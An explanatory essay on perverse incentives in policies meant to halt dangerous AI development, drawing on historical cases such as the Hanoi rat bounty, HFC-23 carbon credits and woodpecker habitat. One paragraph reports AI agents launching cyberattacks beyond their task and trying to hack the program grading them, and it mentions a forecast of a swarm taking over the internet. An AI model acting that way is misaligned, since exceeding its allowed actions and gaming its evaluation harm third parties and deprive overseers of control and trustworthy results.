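# Perverse incentives and heavy-handed policies to halt dangerous AI development

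## What are perverse incentives, and what would a policy to halt dangerous AI involve?

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty in a policy that makes people act against the policy's purpose. For example, paying teachers for high test scores may lead some to secretly correct their pupils' answers. Economists have studied the problem mostly in areas such as tax, policing and public health, but it now also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies worry about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the probability of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Some of them want governments to halt the most dangerous work.

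Any rule strong enough to halt dangerous AI development also gives people strong reasons to evade or misuse it. A laboratory could hide its work, keep each system just under a legal threshold, or falsely accuse a rival. People who agree that some of this would happen still disagree about whether it is a reason to reject the policy or an acceptable harm in return for a lower chance of catastrophe.

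### The rats of Hanoi

One of the best-documented perverse incentives comes from Hanoi in 1902, under French colonial rule. Michael Vann, an American historian of the French empire, pieced the story together from colonial records in a 2003 article and in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2018), a graphic history illustrated by Liz Clarke.

Rats thrived in the sewers the French had laid under their quarter of the city. Plague was spreading through Asian ports, and scientists had recently linked it to rats, so in April 1902 the administration sent paid Vietnamese hunters into the sewers. They killed thousands of rats a day, and more than 20,000 on one day in June, but the rats kept coming. The administration also offered the public a bounty of one cent per rat. Officials did not want to dispose of the carcasses, so they asked for only the tails.

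Before long, people noticed live rats with no tails. Hunters were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so that they could breed and supply more tails. Others brought rats in from outside the city, and inspectors found people on the outskirts raising rats for the bounty. The administration dropped the bounty. It had wanted fewer rats, but paying for tails served that goal only as long as killing a rat was the easiest way to get its tail.

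A similar story about cobras is much better known. In it, British officials in Delhi pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras to collect the money. When the officials cancel the bounty, the breeders release their worthless snakes, and Delhi ends up with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous with his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, and "cobra effect" has become a common name for policies that make a problem worse. The evidence that this happened is poor. British authorities in India did pay bounties for snakes, but historians have not found a contemporary record of people breeding and releasing cobras in Delhi.

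The two stories support different conclusions. The cobra bounty, if it happened, raised the number of snakes. Nobody counted the rats of Hanoi, so nobody knows whether the city ended up with more of them than it would have had without a bounty. Vann's evidence establishes that the bounty paid people to keep rats alive, but the records do not show how much this offset the killing.

### Costs, accidents and agents

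Hanoi's bounty on rat tails created a perverse incentive because it gave people a reason to farm rats, which worked against its aim of having fewer rats. Many bad results don't involve perverse incentives. The money Hanoi spent on tails was an ordinary cost that anyone could foresee, and a hunter who caught a disease in the sewers had an accident.

The same distinctions apply to AI. Suppose a government forbids companies to train AI systems above a certain size. If a hospital gets a useful diagnostic tool two years late, that harm comes from the ban itself. An inspector who misreads a form and closes a harmless project has made a mistake. A company that moves its training to a secret site, where no outsider can check its precautions, is responding to a perverse incentive. The delay of the diagnostic tool may well be the worst of these harms, and it is a fair objection to the ban. Redesigning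 the penalties might keep the company from hiding its training, but it would not bring the tool any sooner.

Many perverse incentives arise from the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when their interests differ from yours and you cannot fully observe them. (An "agent" here is a person or organisation acting for another, not a piece of software.) For example, an estate agent might sell a house on a 2 per cent commission. If waiting another month would raise the price by £10,000, the seller would gain £9,800 and the agent £200. The agent would therefore rather close the sale today, and the seller cannot easily tell whether the advice to accept an offer is honest. In Hanoi, the administration was the principal and the hunters were its agents, and it saw nothing of their work except the tails. A legislature has the same difficulty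 with any agency it sets up to enforce its laws.

### Why some people want to halt dangerous AI

Developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to ensure that a trained system pursues the aims they intended. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but if a system were far more capable than the people overseeing it, they might have no chance to correct the error. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Their letter called for binding standards set by the government rather than by the companies (ARI, 2026).

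Much of the alarm came from events that summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that two things had convinced him of the need to slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work to build their successors. Amodei wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the program that was grading them.

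Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned with its makers' wishes. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even if this forecast came true, the harm would fall well short of extinction. People who want a halt are extrapolating further, to systems nobody has built yet.

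Competition makes it hard for AI companies to stop on their own, even if they believe the systems they are building are dangerous. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, and someone else builds the dangerous system anyway. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down but still find it ruinous to go first. Advocates of a halt therefore appeal to governments, which can bind every company under their jurisdiction at once.

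### From disclosure to prohibition

"Halting dangerous AI" can refer to quite different policies. The lightest rely on promises from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) put its terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

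A disclosure law turns some of those promises into duties. The developer has to publish information about its systems, write down how it manages their risks, and report serious incidents. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress from both parties proposed in July, was largely a disclosure law. It also included independent audits and scaled the duties to the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under a pure disclosure law, a company that reports an alarming risk may carry on, and the law relies on embarrassment, lawsuits or worried customers to restrain it.

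A policy that goes further is to test AI systems and let the government block their release. Evaluators check whether a system could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its overseers' control. The timing matters because a test just before public release comes after the developer has trained the system and possibly used it internally for months. To address a related problem, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

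Limiting the inputs to AI restricts development itself. The most common proposal is a cap on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute is convenient to regulate because chips are physical, expensive and fairly easy to count, but it is only a rough measure of danger. A newer idea is to limit AI-run research, for instance by requiring people to direct and check the work when AI systems help design their successors.

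A temporary pause stops a whole category of work for a set period. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers did not comply. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the systems of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He describes today's models as a "gold mine" for such research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

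Unlike a pause, which has an end date, a ban lasts until the conditions for lifting it are met. In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, especially in China, so advocates of a ban usually want a treaty. Under such a treaty, governments would locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use, possibly for decades.

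Fines and bounties against individuals don't quite fit on this scale, because they can be used to enforce any of the other rules. Most proposals penalise companies, but a harsher regime would also fine the engineers and executives who take part in forbidden work, or pay people to expose them. In a fine-insured bounty, for example, the offender's fine goes to whoever exposes the offence, and insurance guarantees the payment.

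A heavy-handed policy forbids, caps or severely punishes an activity, rather than asking for disclosure or voluntary care. The power to block a release meets that definition. But a government could hold that power for years and use it twice without slowing the underlying research, so a heavy-handed policy doesn't necessarily halt development.

### The position in December 2026

No country has halted the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, but employees of the leading AI companies are now asking for the means to slow it. On July 28 they published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. By the start of August, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub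 Pachocki.

The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the speed of automated AI research. They wanted a way to slow that research if the need arises, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request was narrower than some headlines suggested. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), noted that they acknowledged no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording.

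Amodei's September essay went further and asked for a slowdown in three parts. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it can be verified. Amodei explicitly said that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The sequel does propose a legal speed limit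 to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Critics have attacked this position on two grounds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October and gave that suspicion some support. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in the hope of pulling its rivals towards better safety practices. Leading also speeds the field up, and Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate".

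Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both bills leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended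 actions against third parties. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

SAFE comes closest to a halt. It would let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require companies to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, but the bill, as they describe it, sets no particular limit, so a regulator could leave the power unused. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. One of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican.

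California lawmakers have since proposed a more direct measure. Their package, introduced on December 7, includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Unlike the three federal bills, it would write a pause into the statute itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, but they could move some of their work out of the state.

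## When does a perverse incentive defeat a policy?

The federal bills and the California package would all give some developers a reason to evade them, and so would any replacement. To argue for voting no, an objector therefore also has to say how much damage the evasion would do compared with the good the policy would do, and whether legislators could pass something better.

### The net value of a policy

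A short formula keeps these questions apart. Let *a* be the cut in the probability of catastrophe that a policy would achieve if everyone responded as its drafters intended, and *b* the increase in that probability that comes from perverse responses. Let *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the policy's other costs, such as delayed medicines, inspectors' salaries and fines on innocent people. Then:

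net value = (*a* − *b*) × *L* − *C*

*L* and *C* must be in the same unit, such as money or lives. Suppose a ban would cut the probability of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if everyone obeyed it, but secret work adds back 1 point. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and the ban's other costs are 10 units, the net value is 0.03 × 1,000 − 10, or 20 units. The offset ratio, *b*/*a*, is 0.25, which means perverse responses undo a quarter of the intended reduction.

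Both *a* and *b* are differences from what would happen without the policy. If a company would have trained a dangerous system in secret anyway, its secrecy doesn't count toward *b*.

Side benefits count too, though analysts often forget them. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) criticised American regulators and judges for looking for the harmful side effects of safety rules but not the helpful ones, which biased the results against regulation. One of its examples is a limit on carbon monoxide in car exhausts, which was meant to make the air cleaner but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Similarly, inspectors who visit data centres to enforce a compute cap might also notice poor security that would let criminals steal a model. A side benefit adds to *a* if it lowers the probability of catastrophe, and otherwise reduces *C*.

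### Three grounds for rejection

A policy can fail this test in three ways. It backfires, making catastrophe more likely, if *b* is greater than *a* (an offset ratio above one). It reduces the risk but costs more than the reduction is worth if (*a* − *b*) × *L* is positive but smaller than *C*. And even a policy with a positive net value is the wrong choice if another available policy has a higher net value.

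People who want a halt sometimes argue that the stakes are too high to worry about side effects. That is a fair reply to the objection that a policy costs too much. The ban above costs 10 units and cuts the risk of catastrophe by a net 3 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost 200 units, the ban is not worth it, because the benefit is only 6 units. At 1,000 units, the benefit is 30 and the ban is clearly worthwhile.

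If the policy backfires, the same argument counts against it, because a larger *L* makes the ban worse. Suppose perverse responses add 5 points instead of 1, so that the ban raises the risk by 1 point on balance. The net value is then −12 units with *L* at 200, −20 with *L* at 1,000, and −110 with *L* at 10,000. People who agree that a ban would backfire should therefore reject it, even if they disagree about how bad extinction would be or whether anyone should multiply probabilities by losses of that size.

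Comparing policies by their offset ratios can be misleading. Suppose a strict policy cuts the risk by 4 points but adds back 1, and a milder one cuts it by 2 points but adds back 0.2. The milder policy has the lower offset ratio, 10 per cent against 25, but the strict policy cuts the risk by 3 points on balance and the milder one by only 1.8. At equal cost the strict policy is better, even though it adds back five times as much risk. If it costs more, it is still better as long as the extra 1.2 points are worth the extra cost, which means that *L* must be more than about 83 times the difference in *C*.

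The alternative has to be one that a legislature could pass and enforce. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach to policy, which judges an existing arrangement by comparing it with an ideal one. A critic of an AI ban who prefers a treaty with perfect verification makes this mistake. Doing nothing is available, and has a net value of zero by definition, but it leaves the original risk of catastrophe unchanged. Some policies are compatible with each other, so legislators can adopt both.

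### Weakening a policy, reversing it, and harming other people

Disobedience weakens a ban, but it can't make the ban backfire unless the people who disobey do something more dangerous than they did before. Suppose ten laboratories contribute equally to a risk of 4 points, and a ban would remove all of it if all of them obeyed. One laboratory moves its work to a secret site. If the work is as dangerous there as it was before, *b* is 0.4 points and the offset ratio is 10 per cent. If it becomes three times as dangerous, perhaps because no outsider can check the precautions, *b* is 1.2 points and the ratio is 30 per cent.

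In this model, the offset ratio is the share of the work that continues multiplied by how much more dangerous that work has become. If one laboratory in ten evades the ban, the ban backfires only when secrecy makes the work more than ten times as dangerous. If half evade it, the threshold falls to twice as dangerous. Real laboratories don't contribute equally, and a single reckless leader could account for most of the risk. Still, someone who predicts a backfire should be able to estimate how much work would continue and explain why it would be so much more dangerous.

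Other perverse responses harm people without changing the probability of catastrophe. If a company falsely accuses a rival's engineer of forbidden work and the engineer loses their job, that harm counts toward *C*. A large enough *L* will outweigh it in the formula, which is one reason to be uneasy about relying on the formula alone.

Writers on health and safety have a more detailed classification. According to Rascoff and Revesz, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener asked in *Risk versus Risk* (1995) whether a side effect is the same type of harm as the original risk and whether it falls on the same people. When regulators banned cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, over fears of cancer, consumers switched to saccharin, which studies also linked to cancer. Graham and Wiener call this a risk offset, since it is the same harm to the same people. Stripping white asbestos out of a school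 can release fibres that would otherwise have stayed in place, so the workers who remove it bear a risk on behalf of the pupils. That is a risk transfer. (A different harm to the same people is a risk substitution, and a different harm to different people is a risk transformation.)

The distinction between an offset and a transfer disappears when a catastrophe would reach everyone. If an American laboratory moves dangerous work abroad, Americans are still exposed to the risk, so the move belongs in *b*.

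*C* can also include deaths. Sunstein's *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996) describes a dispute over a rule on workplace air contaminants, which the US safety agency expected to save eight to thirteen lives a year. James McRae, acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, objected that the cost of compliance might kill more people than that, because it would make people poorer and poorer people tend to die younger. The agency replied that the evidence was highly speculative. Senator John Glenn called the argument an "Alice-in-Wonderland type claim", and the White House office backed down. Sunstein thought the effect was real enough for governments to take seriously. If he was right, a ban on AI that slowed economic growth could cause deaths even if nobody evaded it.

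### Uncertainty, trials and reversible policies

Nobody knows *a* or *b* for an AI policy in advance. Suppose legislators think a ban has a 70 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 3 points on balance and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by 5. The expected cut is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 points. If the 3-point cut were certain, the ban would be worth having when *L* was more than about 33 times *C*. With the chance of a backfire, *L* must be more than about 167 times *C*. If that chance were above 37.5 per cent, the ban would be expected to raise the risk, and no value of *L* could justify it.

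Finding out more before committing can therefore be very valuable. If a quick, free trial could show for certain whether the ban would backfire, legislators would adopt the ban only if it was going to work, and the expected cut would be 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 points. Even a trial that was right only 80 per cent of the time would still raise the expected cut to about 1.4 points. Alternatively, legislators could adopt the ban at once and repeal it if it backfired. If they repealed it after a fifth of the damage, the bad outcome would be a rise of 1 point instead of 5.

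| Choice | Expected cut in risk | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt permanently, with no trial | 0.6 points | 167 × *C* |
| Adopt, and repeal after a fifth of the damage | 1.8 points | 56 × *C* |
| Run a trial that is right 80 per cent of the time | 1.4 points | 45 × *C* |
| Run a trial that is always right | 2.1 points | 33 × *C* |

The policy with a repeal option requires a larger *L* than the imperfect trial, even though its expected cut is bigger. This is because the table is calculated on the assumption that legislators incur all of *C* even if they repeal the ban, whereas after a trial they incur it only if they go ahead.

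A real trial takes time, and the catastrophe could happen while it is running. In this example, leaving *C* aside, the delay would have to forfeit about 71 per cent of the benefit before a perfect trial became worse than immediate adoption. The answer would be different for a ban that was very unlikely to backfire, because the trial would probably not change the decision. Sunstein proposed a similar rule for when an agency should investigate side effects before acting. The agency should consider the harm that continues during the delay, the expense of the investigation, and the chance that the findings would lead to a better decision. Sunstein admitted that this is somewhat circular, because an agency has to guess how serious a side effect is to decide whether to study it.

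AI policies are hard to test for another reason. A one-year compute cap in one state might reveal how many companies moved their training elsewhere, but observers would still have to guess how the moves affected the probability of catastrophe. Companies might also behave better than usual during the trial, or deliberately make it fail.

Repealing a policy only helps with damage that ends when the policy does, so a policy that can be repealed is not always reversible. A pause might create a compute overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas, and lifting the pause would then set off sudden progress. Developers who had learned to work in secret might also stay hidden after the repeal.

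### Merton on unanticipated consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. One is ignorance, since people often have to act before they can learn enough. Another is error, such as assuming that a method that worked before will work again. People may also want an immediate result so badly that they ignore later effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or their values may require an action regardless of its consequences. Merton's example of this comes from Max Weber, who thought that Protestants had worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and that the wealth they built up had then weakened their religious discipline.

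Merton's last reason is that a public prediction can change what people do, so that it doesn't come true. Marx predicted that workers would become steadily poorer under capitalism. Merton suggested that socialist preaching had helped workers organise, which slowed the decline that Marx expected. Warnings about AI could work the same way. If governments heed them and no catastrophe follows, it will be hard to tell whether the policy worked or the danger was never there.

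Merton's argument supports leaving some room in the estimate for responses that nobody has thought of, some of which may be helpful. It would be a stretch to cite it as evidence that bold policies usually fail, because Merton didn't estimate how often plans go wrong and explicitly distinguished unforeseen consequences from undesirable ones. Also, critics have already foreseen many of the perverse responses to an AI halt, and a drafter who knows that companies may move abroad can plan for it.

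### Hirschman on the claim that reforms backfire

In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that opponents of reform often say it will achieve the opposite of its aim. He expanded the lecture into a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which describes three standard objections. The perversity thesis is that a reform will make the problem worse, which means that *b* exceeds *a*. The futility thesis is that the reform will change nothing important, either because it never had much effect or because responses cancel it out. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform will endanger something valuable that people already have, which is a large item in *C*.

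Hirschman found the perversity thesis in attacks on the French Revolution, on votes for ordinary people and on the welfare state. In the early nineteenth century, critics of England's Poor Laws said that poor relief created poverty. In 1984 the American writer Charles Murray said much the same about modern welfare: "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead." If people make this objection to nearly every reform, hearing it about a new one is little evidence that it is true.

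Hirschman also doubted that reforms backfire nearly as often as their critics claim. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but he thought it quite unlikely that they increase the total number of fatal accidents. In the typical case "some positive margin survives", which means the offset ratio is below one. Some policies provoke hardly any response. Few people, for example, would blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. A policy can also have an undeserved reputation for backfiring. Colombians widely believed that Law 200, a land reform of 1936, had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. Hirschman studied the historical record and concluded that the law had done considerable good.

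Attempts to remove a perverse incentive can do more harm than the incentive itself. In response to complaints that poor relief rewarded idleness, Parliament restricted it to workhouses in 1834 and made them harsh enough to deter people from applying. The workhouses split up families and required the poor to wear special clothing. Riots followed, and Hirschman thought it became clear that there were worse evils than the idleness Parliament had set out to prevent.

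None of this proves that any particular warning is wrong. Hirschman was studying a style of argument, and deliberately left aside whether the critics of welfare were right. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), Sunstein agreed that people often make these objections without evidence, but gave cases where they may be correct. For example, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that automatically enrolling workers in pension plans can reduce total saving. More people join, but many stay at a low default contribution, such as 3 per cent of pay, when they would have chosen a higher one. Sunstein proposed testing such claims instead of debating them. He also accused two critics of mild behavioural policies, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, of using reactionary rhetoric. They objected in *The rhetoric of reaction extended* (2023) that Hirschman had been writing about powerful interests resisting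 major reforms, whereas they wanted larger reforms than Sunstein did.

Hirschman's optimism is also hard to apply to AI. He expected perverse effects to be uncommon partly because governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice and correct mistakes. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be a single large step. His argument applies better to a limited cap with regular reviews.

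Hirschman also had advice for reformers. An essay for The American Prospect describes a proposal to take child support directly from absent fathers' wages. Someone circulated a memorandum listing everything that could go wrong: fathers might take undeclared jobs, press for abortions, or move to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought such lists were useful, but pointed out that being able to imagine a response is very little evidence of how many people will choose it. Reformers also can't foresee all the remedies they may find once trouble starts. Likewise, a long list of ways to evade an AI ban doesn't provide an estimate of *b*.

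In the same essay, Hirschman criticises three of reformers' own stock arguments. Two are that history is on their side and that their proposals will never conflict with earlier achievements. The third, which he most wanted them to give up, is that disaster is so close that they must act regardless of the consequences. The disaster he had in mind was usually revolution, which reformers invoked to win support for programmes they could have defended on grounds of justice alone. Advocates of an AI halt can't follow this advice completely, because the whole purpose of the policy is to prevent a disaster. But they do have to provide evidence for the disaster, and they can drop "regardless of the consequences", since a badly designed halt could itself cause the disaster.

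## How often have perverse incentives outweighed a policy's benefits?

Hirschman thought that policies seldom backfire, but nobody appears to have measured how often they do. That would require a random sample of policies and an estimate of the offset ratio for each. Economists have instead studied individual policies where they could measure the response, often because critics were already complaining about those policies. For two of these, carbon credits for a waste gas and legal protection for a woodpecker, the response undid much of the benefit, and in some places all of it. For two others, energy efficiency and hospital waiting times, people also responded in ways that undermined the policy, but a good part of the benefit seems to have survived.

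### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant called HCFC-22. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned a tonne could earn 11,700 credits and sell them abroad. Each credit allowed the buyer to emit an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The credits were meant to make climate targets cheaper to meet, not to cut emissions further. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) calls such credits "a zero-sum game for the atmosphere" even when they work. If a factory earns credits for a cut that didn't happen, total emissions go up.

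Two Russian chemical plants earned 54 million credits for burning HFC-23 and a second waste gas, SF6. The rules at first contained safeguards against making extra waste, but in June 2011 two of the three projects dropped them and backdated the change to January 2010. Credits still sold for more than €10 at the time, and burning the gas cost far less. The plants' waste output immediately jumped to record levels, mainly because they made more waste per tonne of product. At one plant, the SF6 waste rate rose from 2 to 16.9 per cent after the plant started claiming credits, as Yeo (2015) reported in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*.

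Kollmuss and her co-authors report that 28 to 33 million of the credits were undeserved, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued without safeguards. That gives an offset ratio of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of the cuts the plants claimed. This part of the scheme clearly backfired even though this ratio is below 1, because the plants received about 42 million credits for 9 to 14 million tonnes of real cuts. If the buyers used all the credits, emissions rose by 28 to 33 million tonnes on balance. Russia would normally have had to make up the difference, because each credit used up one of its own emission allowances, but it had a large surplus of those after the collapse of Soviet industry.

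The evidence on the Clean Development Mechanism, a much larger scheme for developing countries, is more mixed. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when it earned them no credits. The European Union and New Zealand banned the credits from their carbon markets. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, later pointed out that some of the scheme's rules were strict, so plants also burned a lot of gas without being credited for it. Plants still took part because the profits were so large. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016), a plant could destroy the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24.

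In the central estimate for 12 projects in China and Mexico, plants received undeserved credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 and no credits for another 5,941 tonnes that they did destroy, so the scheme cut emissions by only 15 tonnes. Munnings and colleagues also modelled the scheme without perverse responses and found that, on the same assumptions, it would have cut emissions by 5,129 tonnes. The offset ratio, meaning the share of the benefit lost to perverse responses, is therefore almost exactly one. If emissions would otherwise have grown quickly, gaming reduces the cut only from 37,495 tonnes to 34,000, a ratio of 0.09. If the plants would soon have installed the equipment anyway, the scheme would have raised emissions even without gaming. The answer depends on how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme, which nobody can observe.

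Governments later simply required plants to destroy the gas. China reported destroying 98 per cent of its HFC-23 in 2017, and India ordered its producers to burn all of theirs. If the reports had been right, world emissions would have fallen to about 2,400 tonnes that year. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, used atmospheric measurements to estimate emissions and found they were 12,500 tonnes higher. Either the cuts had not fully happened or somebody was making HCFC-22 without reporting it. Emissions have fallen since 2019, but Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that in 2021 they were still about five times the reported figure. Ending the payments removed the reason to make extra gas, but factories could still save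 money by venting it and reporting that they had burned it.

### Early logging under the Endangered Species Act

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to kill a protected animal or damage its habitat. It protects the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines in the American South. In the 1980s, an owner whose land had a colony had to leave 60 to 300 acres of forest standing, which could cost up to $200,000 in lost timber. Owners without woodpeckers could cut the same kind of forest freely. The safest course was therefore to cut pines before they were old enough to attract the birds, and doing so was legal. The National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique in a 1996 guide.

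*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested how common it was for landowners to cut trees early to keep protected woodpeckers away, using records of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. A 50-year-old stand with no woodpeckers in the area had a 44 per cent chance of being cut in that period, compared with 51 per cent for a similar stand with 171 colonies within 15 miles. Most owners near the birds thus behaved no differently, but a minority seem to have cut decades early. One of them, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80.

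In the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, Lueck and Michael calculated that early logging destroyed enough forest for 21 to 67 colonies. The Act protected about 84 colonies on private land there, which suggests an offset ratio between 0.25 and 0.80. The low figure comes from counting only colonies within five miles, a measure that had no statistically significant effect on logging. The two measures with significant effects give ratios of 0.65 and 0.80.

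Even these figures are rough. The true ratio would be lower if birds would never have moved into some of the lost forest, and higher if some of the 84 colonies would have survived without the Act or if owners kept logging early after 1990. The calculation also leaves out public land, where about four-fifths of the surviving colonies lived. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near the birds were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* cites four studies of this kind as powerful evidence that the Act "may be endangering endangered species on private land". But evidence that owners respond to the Act doesn't establish that it does more harm than good. By Lueck and Michael's figures, it came close to backfiring on private land but didn't.

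The early logging also seems to have stopped. In 1992 the government began asking for less forest per colony, and in 1995 it started the Safe Harbor programme, under which owners who protect the birds they already have face no new restrictions if more arrive. A follow-up study, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004), surveyed 530 landowners and found little evidence of early logging in the mid-1990s. The survey had less detail about the trees than the earlier records, so it could have missed a small effect.

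### The energy rebound effect

Someone who buys a car that uses half as much fuel per mile also pays half as much per mile, and so may drive further. If the new car would save 100 litres a year over the same distance, but the extra driving uses 20, the rebound effect (another name for the offset ratio) is 20 per cent. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that the rebound could exceed 100 per cent, because more efficient steam engines would make steam power so cheap that Britain would burn more coal.

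*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2016) reviewed the evidence and found little support for a backfire of this kind. The effect is fairly small for individual uses of energy, because people only want to drive so far or heat their homes so much. A 2007 assessment by Steve Sorrell for the UK Energy Research Centre put the direct rebound for cars and household heating in rich countries at less than 30 per cent, and perhaps nearer 10 per cent for cars.

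The effect on the whole economy is harder to measure. Drivers who save on petrol may spend the money on flights, and cheaper energy may lead to new products and faster growth. Gillingham and colleagues admit that economists understand this part poorly. Paul Brockway and colleagues were more pessimistic in a 2021 review, concluding that economy-wide rebound may wipe out more than half of the expected savings. That is still short of a backfire, but well above what the studies of drivers suggest.

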